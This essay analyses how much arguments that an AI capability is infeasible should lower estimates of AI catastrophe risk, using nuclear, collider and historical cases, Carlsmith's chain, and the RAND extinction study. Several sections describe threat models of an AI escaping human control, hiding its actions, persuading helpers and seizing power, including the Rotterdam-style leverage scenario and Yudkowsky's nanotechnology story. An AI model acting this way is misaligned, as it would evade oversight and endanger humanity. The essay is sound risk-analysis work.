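When a report concludes that X is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, so the second term is the whole risk. This applies to an argument that an AI capability is infeasible, because the argument implies that any catastrophe requiring the capability is impossible.

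The correction raises the estimate only because the starting figure is so low that almost any value of P(X|not A) exceeds it. It hardly changes a moderate figure; Ord and colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%. The correction lowers a very high figure, so a person with an elaborate argument that AI is 99% likely to kill everyone should also move their estimate towards what they would believe without the argument.

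### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in three places, which Ord and colleagues separate as

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

T means that the background theory is good enough for the purpose, M that the model built from it fits the case, and C that the calculations are correct. For example, to predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer uses a theory of gravity to build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of particular bodies, and then does the calculations.

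Calculation is the only part of an infeasibility argument with even a roughly known error rate. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and estimate about one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

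Retractions offer one way to estimate how often whole papers are seriously flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many bad papers never get retracted. But a commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, objected that physicists had examined the collider safety papers far more closely than anyone examines an average paper. The retraction rate is therefore only a rough starting point for estimating the chance that a particular argument is wrong.

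There are no such error rates for theories and models, only individual examples of error. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, so better arithmetic would not have corrected his estimate.

Recent AI impossibility proofs are most likely to go wrong at the model stage. Guerzhoy found a flaw of this kind in van Rooij and colleagues' proof, which covered arbitrary data when the question was about human data. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives such a proof a 98% chance of being right in its theory, 93% in its model and 99% in its calculation, or 90% overall. Checking every line by computer would raise the calculation figure to nearly 100%, but the overall figure only to 91%. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but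 a person still has to judge whether the definitions describe the AI systems people are worried about.

### The correction applied to AI

In the earlier worked example, complete trust in a proof that capability C is infeasible moved the observer's total risk from 8.4% to the residual risk of 2%. Now suppose, again for illustration, that the observer thinks the proof is 90% likely to be sound, and would return to 8.4% if it failed. Then

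total risk = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8.4% = 1.8% + 0.84% ≈ 2.6%.

If the proof is only 50% likely to be sound, the estimate is 5.2%.

The observer goes back to 8.4%, rather than the 10% that applies when C is definitely feasible, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For instance, someone who argues that whales aren't fish because they are too big has made a bad argument for a true claim. An observer who finds a flaw in a proof returns to what they believed before reading it, which in this example is that there is a 20% chance that C is infeasible for some other reason.

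The observer's estimate before hearing the argument can be hard to determine. If their 20% chance of infeasibility came partly from an early version of the same argument, they should lower it when the argument fails. If it drops to 10%, the fallback would be 9.2%. The fallback could also be lower than 8.4% if the flaw looks easy to repair or part of the argument survives.

The correction here is small compared with Ord and colleagues' thousandfold increase because 2% is not tiny to begin with. It matters more for the single catastrophe K that depends on C. If K accounts for the whole gap between 10% and 2%, the proof appeared to cut its probability from 8% to zero, but a 10% chance of error leaves it at 0.1 × 0.8 × 8%, or 0.64%, which is about 1 in 160.

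A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is only 1%, and the total risk falls to about 2.1%. But arguments for the same conclusion often share a premise. Two papers that both assume a machine must copy the brain to match it, for example, count as little more than one argument. Even if the second argument would fail only half the time when the first does, the chance that both fail is 5% and the estimate is 2.3%.

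### Igniting the atmosphere

The best-known attempt to rule out a man-made apocalypse by calculation began in 1942, at a meeting of atomic scientists in Berkeley. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough heat to fuse the surrounding nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that this could not happen, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic.

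However, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The scientists relied on theoretical estimates when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report, LA-602, in 1946.

LA-602 compares the rate at which fusion heats air with the rate at which fast electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the heating outpaces the loss. The three authors deliberately exaggerated the heating. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, about the maximum possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, by a factor of at least 1.6. The margin was narrowest at around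 a hundred billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to completely fission more than a thousand tonnes of material.

LA-602's argument against atmospheric ignition is an unusually good infeasibility argument, because its known errors all overstate the chance of ignition. Physicists at Oak Ridge who measured the reactions with an accelerator in the 1950s found fusion even less likely than LA-602 had assumed. But overestimating the known reactions doesn't rule out an unknown one. LA-602 concedes that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable".

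Ord is more critical of the wartime check. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists badly wanted their country to have the bomb. According to a 1959 magazine account repeated in Nautilus, the physicist Arthur Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Ord thinks the scientists should have insisted on a less than 1% chance of a major error. But even if that chance were 1%, meeting Compton's limit would require the chance of ignition given such an error to be below 0.03%, and a calculation of reaction rates can't supply that second number.

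### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll. The designers' best guess for its yield was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Other accounts give predictions of 5 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

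The fuel contained lithium-6, which the designers expected to contribute to the explosion, and lithium-7, which they expected to do nothing. But lithium-7 also reacted and added an enormous amount of energy. According to Brookings, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, so the designers had treated most of it as inert. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction. The range of 4 to 8 megatons covered only their uncertainty within that model, which is why the true figure could be almost twice the upper limit.

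Ord uses Castle Bravo to cast doubt on the ignition check. The same laboratory had worked on predicting Bravo's yield for much longer, with better knowledge of fusion, and still got it badly wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Bravo's designers wanted an accurate figure, while LA-602 deliberately overestimated. An error of Bravo's size, a factor of 2.5, would have eliminated LA-602's narrowest safety margin, but only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air. Similarly, an AI sceptic's conclusion can survive some large errors if the sceptic estimates that a capability would need ten thousand times the available resources, but not if the estimate is only twice what is available.

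### Collider safety

The two main disasters people have feared from particle colliders are that a collision could create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a black hole that swallows the Earth. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

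Physicists quantified this risk for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving too fast to do much harm, while one made in a head-on collision might be slow. They therefore estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would make in open space, how many would end up inside stars, and how many stars would explode as a result. They compared this with the explosions astronomers see and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

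The original safety argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. After allowing for this, they calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the original limit, so the argument's conclusion held despite the flaw.

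*The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces several versions of the argument that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would not be a danger. At first physicists thought colliders were far too weak to make black holes. Around 2001, new theories with extra dimensions implied that the collider might make one every second. A CERN safety study in 2003 accepted this but concluded that the black holes would evaporate at once through the radiation Stephen Hawking had predicted, so there was no "conceivable risk". The next year William Unruh, a leading authority on the subject, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit this radiation "remains an open question". Unruh said that critics had missed the point and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN still needed a better argument.

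In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-layer argument that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. First, several different theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and already done their damage. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers can still see. Each layer matters only if the earlier ones fail, so together they leave a much smaller chance of error than any one of them would alone.

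Two of CERN's rationales lost much of their force within a few years, so a suspicious reader could say that CERN kept its conclusion and went looking for reasons. That is a fair criticism of how much confidence each study expressed, but the last argument rests on stars that exist regardless of who looked for them or why.

If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues still thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰.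 No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that number. A one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, combined with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if the reasoning is mistaken, already gives a probability of 10⁻¹².

### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, told the British Association that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard later wrote that experts who declared something impossible had always irritated him. After reading about the speech in the newspaper, he wondered whether Rutherford might be wrong, and realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction.

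Rutherford's argument was right about protons, but it did not apply to atomic energy in general. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that his talk was about breaking up nuclei with accelerated protons, and that the newspaper mentioned neutrons only briefly. The nucleus repels protons because both are positively charged, so most of the energy used to fire them is wasted. Neutrons have no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them in this way. The press dropped what qualifications there were. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hopes of releasing the atom's energy.

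The refutation took longer than the story suggests. Historians dispute whether Szilard had the idea that very day and how clear it was. He didn't know of any element that would work, nobody discovered fission until December 1938, and the first chain reaction followed in December 1942. In 1933 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would get useful power from atoms within five years, but not to conclude that nobody ever would. Ord also mentions evidence that Rutherford privately thought atomic energy might one day decide a war, and may have wanted to discourage people from pursuing it.

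Even after the discovery of fission, experts could sound more dismissive than they were. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said it was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord has heard AI researchers and safety experts talk past each other in the same way. When an expert calls an AI capability out of the question, it is worth asking what probability they would give it.

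### Which impossibility claims people remember

Ord concludes from such cases that experts' dismissals are much weaker evidence than they seem. But the Rutherford story is well known because he turned out to be wrong. People rarely tell stories about correct dismissals, such as physicists saying that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, so the well-known cases are a biased sample.

Selective retelling can badly distort the record of experts' claims that something is impossible. Suppose experts have declared 100 inventions impossible and were right about 95 of them. Popular books retell four of the five mistakes and two of the 95 correct judgments. A reader who knows only those six cases would conclude that experts are wrong two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

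To find out how often impossibility claims are wrong, someone would have to collect every such claim made in a field by a certain date, before knowing how each turned out. They would also have to separate claims that one method will fail, such as "protons won't do it", from claims that no method can work. Without such a count, the historical cases are poor evidence of how often impossibility arguments fail, though they are good evidence of how they fail.

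The record has the opposite bias for arguments that something can't destroy the world. If one of these arguments had failed, nobody would be left to write about it, so the record can contain only successes, however risky the experiments were. This applies Tegmark and Bostrom's point about planets to safety reports. Smaller failures, such as Castle Bravo and the flawed Brookhaven analysis, are therefore more informative, because they involved serious people with a lot at stake and people survived to study them.

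### Far-fetched dangers

If every proof of safety might be wrong, no danger ever quite goes away, however silly. One commenter on Schneier's blog made fun of this with the "pencilet". According to this theory, all matter secretly wants to be a pencil, and dropping one hard enough will convert the universe. Physicists would object, but give them a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a 1 in 10 chance of being real if they are. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, and with six billion lives at stake, the commenter wrote, the expected deaths are in the millions. (They are 60,000. The parody contains a calculation error.)

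Ord and colleagues had already answered the pencil parody. Since nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would, and the two risks cancel. The parody's result also depends on the 1 in 10 figure, which the commenter made up. Another commenter made the underlying point more seriously, arguing that finding a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't prove there is danger. If a paper showing that the author won't be impaled by a unicorn has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of impalement is still far below 1 in 10,000. The formula gives the same result, because it multiplies the chance of a flaw by P(X|not A), which is practically zero for unicorns.

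Others on the blog complained that nobody can know P(X|not A) for a speculative danger, so the answer only reflects the value the analyst chose. This is largely true for strangelets, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. They also apply their method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their argument is mistaken and readers should accept the report's one-in-a-billion figure, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

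Unlike with pencils, there are reasons to take the danger from AI seriously besides the possibility of error. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price discusses "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. He accepts this as a reasonable objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Many of the field's leading scientists are concerned. In the worked example, the fallback of 8.4% is the probability the observer assigned before seeing the proof, and it has to rest on evidence about AI.

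Price goes further and argues that people who want to set aside a risk to everyone need an exceedingly strong case, because wrongly dismissing such a risk does far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. No infeasibility argument about AI comes close to that standard, and possibly none ever could, since it would need a smaller chance of error than almost any scientific paper has. This is a good reason to keep examining the danger even after someone publishes a proof that it can't arise. But it doesn't make the danger more likely, and an argument that is 90% likely to be sound still justifies lowering the estimate from 8.4% to 2.6%.

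People can stop fearing a far-fetched danger without being certain that it isn't real. This happened with polywater, even though it might well have been real if the case against it was flawed. Several laboratories had separately attributed the apparent polywater to impurities, so an error in any one of their experiments would not have undermined the others.

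## Finding what part the capability plays in the risk argument

In the worked example so far, the assumed risk is 10% if capability C is feasible and 2% if it isn't. How big that gap should be depends on whether the catastrophe can happen without C.

If a burglar has to get through a gate and then a locked door to rob a house, a gate that nobody can open keeps the burglar out. If another house has no gate but has a door and two windows, bricking up one window still leaves the burglar the door and the other window.

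Arguments for AI risk can have either shape. If a catastrophe requires a chain of steps, its probability is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of a step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If it can come by several independent routes, its probability is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ),

where each r is the probability of one route. Setting a single p to zero makes the chain impossible. Setting a single r to zero leaves all the other routes open.

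To find out which shape an argument has, a reader can delete C, keep every capability that is still feasible, and try to reach the same conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step can lower the risk of one pathway, but that nobody should make claims about the overall risk before examining the alternatives. They distinguish between catastrophes that start with a misaligned AI system, people misusing an obedient one, careless organisations, and competitors rushing to deploy. A proof that AI can't make long-term plans would matter a great deal for the risk from a misaligned system, but much less for the risk from a terrorist who has an obedient system and can do the planning.

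### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) and covers the period up to 2070. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

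| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
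| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith chose them in April 2021 and had raised the total to more than 10% by May 2022. Even the original total was very uncertain, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His 65% for feasibility looks particularly low now that AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. Raising only that figure, to 95%, would increase the total from 5.1% to 7.5%.

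In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad calls the feasibility premise "Possibility" and restates all the premises without their conditions. A reader would have to restore those conditions before multiplying the premises' probabilities.

If APS systems are infeasible, the product is zero, but Carlsmith's estimate would not be, because the 5% is a lower bound. AI systems that fall short of the APS definition might still seek power, and somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even with little incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. The total also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

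Suppose the addition is 1.5 points, and 0.5 of this comes from futures without APS systems. Those futures have a 35% chance, so the risk within them is 0.5/35, or about 1.4%. In futures with APS systems, the risk is (5.1 + 1.0)/65, or about 9.4%. This fits Carlsmith's remark that learning a premise was false would make him "a *lot* less worried", at least about the next half-century.

The feasibility premise would be false if APS systems were possible in principle but stayed too expensive to build until 2071. Many claims about the limits of AI don't affect the premise. A proof that superintelligence is impossible wouldn't refute it, because an APS system doesn't have to beat people in every strategically important field. Neither would a proof that no machine can match people at nearly everything. The premise would be false if someone proved that no machine can plan, or that no machine can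 beat the best humans at anything that brings power.

Carlsmith's chain also contains parallel routes. Carlsmith lists eleven factors in how a power-seeking system might succeed, including hacking, money, human helpers, political influence, automated factories, new technology and weapons. If one of these were infeasible, the 40% for permanent disempowerment might fall to, say, 35%, which would lower the total from 5.1% to 4.5%. Losing several at once could lower it much more. Carlsmith points out that an AI system might need laboratories and workers to develop new technology, that big projects are hard to hide, and that people will have AI defences of their own. A system that could neither hack well nor persuade people would have trouble getting the laboratories.

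### Superintelligence as a premise and as an example

Some arguments do depend on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, begins its case with the claim that AI has no ceiling at human level, and its *The Problem* (2024) calls this the underlying reason for the danger. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If nobody can build superintelligence, this conditional prediction could still be correct, but its condition would never be met.

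MIRI supports the claim with examples such as Go, where AI went within about a year from never beating even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Modern transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is good evidence against a ceiling exactly at human level. It is weaker evidence about how far AI can surpass that level in fields where a system can't practice against itself millions of times, as it can in Go.

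A proof that AI can't go far beyond human ability would therefore defeat MIRI's argument but barely affect Carlsmith's. Anyone who says AI risk is overblown because superintelligence is impossible needs to specify which argument they are answering.

It can be hard to tell whether an argument depends on a capability or only uses it as an illustration. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) illustrates a sudden loss of control with a fictional scenario, shown as a chain from a superintelligent AI, through bioweapons and drones, to human extinction. But the accompanying description of the risk requires only a single AI agent competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. A critic who shows that superintelligence is infeasible would therefore still have to answer that description.

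The part a capability plays in a risk argument also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes extinction by a rogue superintelligence as extremely unlikely. It still says that AI could accidentally cause many deaths, potentially millions, for instance if someone builds it into autonomous nuclear weapons and it behaves unexpectedly. It considers this more likely with flawed systems that are not very intelligent. Superintelligence could therefore be necessary for AI to cause extinction but not for it to cause a nuclear war.

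### Four layers of protection

Cappelen and colleagues reverse the usual argument by asking how humanity might survive. They compare safety to four slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and the danger destroys humanity only if it passes through all four. The layers are the technical plateau, a ban on powerful AI (their "cultural plateau"), harmless goals (alignment), and the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

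The probability of doom is the probability that all four layers fail. If each has a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary people, and the last row of the table applies their method to someone more confident in a technical plateau.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
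|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist who expects a technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.25% |

Raising the probability of a technical plateau from 50% to 90% cuts the probability of doom to a fifth of its previous value, because the chance that this layer fails drops from one half to one tenth. This arithmetic isn't specific to infeasibility. A ban with a 90% chance of working would lower the probability of doom by just as much, and people can work to bring about a ban.

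The 1.25% figure is easy to misuse because Cappelen and colleagues define a technical plateau as ruling out any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether it acts alone or a terrorist group uses it. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence is infeasible can't simply use 90% as the probability of a plateau, because a weaker system might be powerful enough to destroy humanity.

Suppose, for illustration, that this person thinks there is only a 30% chance that humanity would be safe from all weaker systems. The probability of a technical plateau is then 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. With the other layers at 50%, the probability of doom is 0.73 × 0.125, or about 9.1%, over seven times the figure in the table. But this is too pessimistic if weaker systems are easier to control. If oversight has an 80% chance of working against them, the total falls to

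0.1 × 0.125 + 0.63 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 4.4%.

The 0.63 is the chance that superintelligence is infeasible but some weaker system is still powerful enough. So a limit on AI ability can lower the risk without eliminating it, by making the remaining systems easier to handle.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there will be a technical plateau. They think AI might reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and they answer the objection that intelligence has no single scale with Bostrom's example of a mind that has human thoughts a trillion times faster. Their most important reply is that even if AI never exceeded human level, millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could come into conflict with people and destroy them. They borrow the word "supernumerosity" for an advantage that comes from numbers rather than superior intelligence.

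Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* objects that this estimate accounts for processing power but not memory. The computers that trained GPT-3 had room for only about 90 copies of it at a time. That figure understates how much work the copies could do, because one loaded copy of a model can work on many separate tasks at once. Nintil doesn't think the number of copies matters much, because one fast system that plans well and forgets nothing could be dangerous enough.

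A bigger weakness in the reply is that it assumes people have already put the AIs in charge of factories and weapons. Without that control, large numbers of human-level AIs would face billions of people who could switch off the electricity. The scenario needs no scientific breakthrough beyond human-level AI, but it does need people to make many decisions to hand over control. A sceptic who accepts human-level AI therefore has to argue that people won't make those decisions, which is a claim about politics and business rather than the limits of machines.

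### The RAND extinction study

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove this. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of civilisation unless it killed everyone.

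They examined three dangers:

- **Nuclear weapons.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with these. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Pathogens.** They could not say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
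- **Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up. Much more powerful gases exist, however, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes the study as calling this a "true extinction threat", although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

Vermeer judged that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to wipe out humanity. The three researchers also identified four things an AI system would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. They concluded that a system lacking any one of these would fail.

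The three weapons are separate routes, but all of them depend on the same four requirements. An infeasibility argument is therefore much more useful against a requirement than against a weapon. Proving that AI can never control nuclear weapons would barely change the study's conclusion, since nuclear weapons alone were not enough anyway. But if the researchers are right that every route requires AI to run without human maintenance, a proof that it never can would rule out all three.

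Richards and colleagues emphasise the same requirement. AI systems depend on mines, power stations, chip factories and undersea cables that people build and repair, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would presumably soon stop working. They think a fully automated economy is a long way off and that each big step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. This is a good argument that AI systems can't yet do without people, but nobody has shown that machines can never maintain machines. The argument also applies only to a system that aims to survive. A system whose only goal was to kill everyone might do so even if it would then stop working, provided it didn't need to keep running to hunt down survivors.

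According to The Sociable, RAND allows that a capable adversary might combine several methods. A disease wouldn't need to be more than 99% lethal, for example, if nuclear weapons hit the surviving population centres. RAND also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A combination of methods could therefore cause extinction even if each would fail alone, and an event unrelated to AI could kill the remaining survivors.

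The study is better evidence about its three methods than about extinction in general, because it doesn't establish that an AI system would have to choose one of them. Its hypothesis that no scenario is "conclusively" an extinction threat also sets an unusual standard, since it could be true even if many scenarios might be extinction threats.

Specialists in existential risk replied that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. They pointed to the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed around 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later by any method, over centuries if necessary, and could even make people build the weapons.

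This is a strong objection to using the RAND study as evidence about existential risk. A permanent loss of control can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, as it is in Carlsmith's argument. Leaving people alive also avoids the maintenance problem, because people in occupied countries usually keep the power stations running. But taking permanent control would also be hard. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that threatened to bomb more cities. An AI system would need some comparable threat, as well as a way to stop people from taking back control over the following centuries. RAND didn't study whether AI could do that, so its findings aren't evidence either way.

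### Closing one of several routes

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI could cause a catastrophe by three independent routes, A, B and C, with probabilities of 4%, 3% and 2%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 8.7%.

If route A is infeasible, the total falls to 4.9%, assuming nobody responds by trying harder on the other two routes. If substitution raises them to 4% and 3%, the total is 6.9%, and about half of the benefit is lost.

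| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8.7% |
| A closed, no substitution | 0% | 3% | 2% | 4.9% |
| A closed, some substitution | 0% | 4% | 3% | 6.9% |
| A closed, heavy substitution | 0% | 5% | 4% | 8.8% |

With heavy substitution, the total is slightly higher than before. Substitution alone would cause this only if the attacker were badly informed, because an attacker who could get better odds from B and C should have been using them already. The total could rise more easily if defenders relaxed after learning that A was impossible.

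Substitution requires an agent pursuing a goal, such as a terrorist group or a power-seeking AI system. Preventing one kind of accident doesn't make another more likely. If an AI system can never launch missiles by mistake, for example, a laboratory leak is no more likely than before. The amount of risk that shifts to other routes therefore depends on how much of route A's 4% came from deliberate attempts. It also depends on whether the alternatives are good enough to tempt an attacker, since they may be slower, more expensive or easier to detect.

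The estimates for B and C need checking even if nobody has ever attempted A. An observer may have given B and C low probabilities by assuming that anyone who wanted to destroy humanity would choose A because it was easier. If A was never possible, that assumption was wrong, and the observer should raise both estimates, even without expecting anyone to change their behaviour.

The formula also assumes that the routes are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose each of them begins with an AI system escaping human control, which has a 10% chance of happening. Once it has escaped, A, B and C succeed with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%. Each route has the same overall probability as before, but the total is now

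10% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 6.6%.

Closing route A lowers this to 10% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or 4.4%. The drop is 2.2 points, compared with 3.8 when the routes were independent, because B or C also succeeds in many of the futures where A would have. If escape were infeasible, the total would be zero. When several routes share a step, an argument that the step is infeasible lowers the risk estimate far more than an equally good argument about one route.

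### Nanotechnology in takeover stories

Molecular nanotechnology is the most disputed case of a capability that might be either a premise of the risk argument or just an illustration. It would use machines the size of molecules to build things with great precision, including copies of themselves. In stories about an AI takeover, it lets a system that starts with only an internet connection quickly gain enormous physical power.

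Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a well-known version in 2022, which Nintil quotes. In it, an AI system orders custom proteins online and tricks somebody into mixing them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds better machines, which spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. On this view, the story is only an example, and a real superintelligence would find a method at least as effective. Yudkowsky also thinks nanotechnology is a sound example because people have analysed in some detail what it could physically achieve.

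In 2013, a user called leplen complained on the forum LessWrong that nanotechnology was a "burdensome detail". A detailed story often feels more convincing than a vague one, but every added detail makes it less probable. "AI takes over using nanotechnology" can't be more likely than "AI takes over". Leplen also thought that nanotechnology sounded needlessly like science fiction and would make people dismiss the whole argument. If leplen is right, advocates who mention nanotechnology make their case look weaker than it is, and a critic who shows that it is infeasible has refuted only that detail.

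Nintil's essay tests whether AI would still be dangerous without certain capabilities. It assumes that nanotechnology can't go beyond what biology already does, and that AI can't improve itself very much or manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist. The system still has speed, a perfect memory and superior planning, and the essay concludes that these produce "plenty of risk", though less than there would be with the more exotic abilities. But the test starts from a human-level system that has no safeguards and whose goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable. It therefore gives reasons to think that a hostile system could be dangerous without nanotechnology, but little evidence of how likely such a system is or how often it would succeed.

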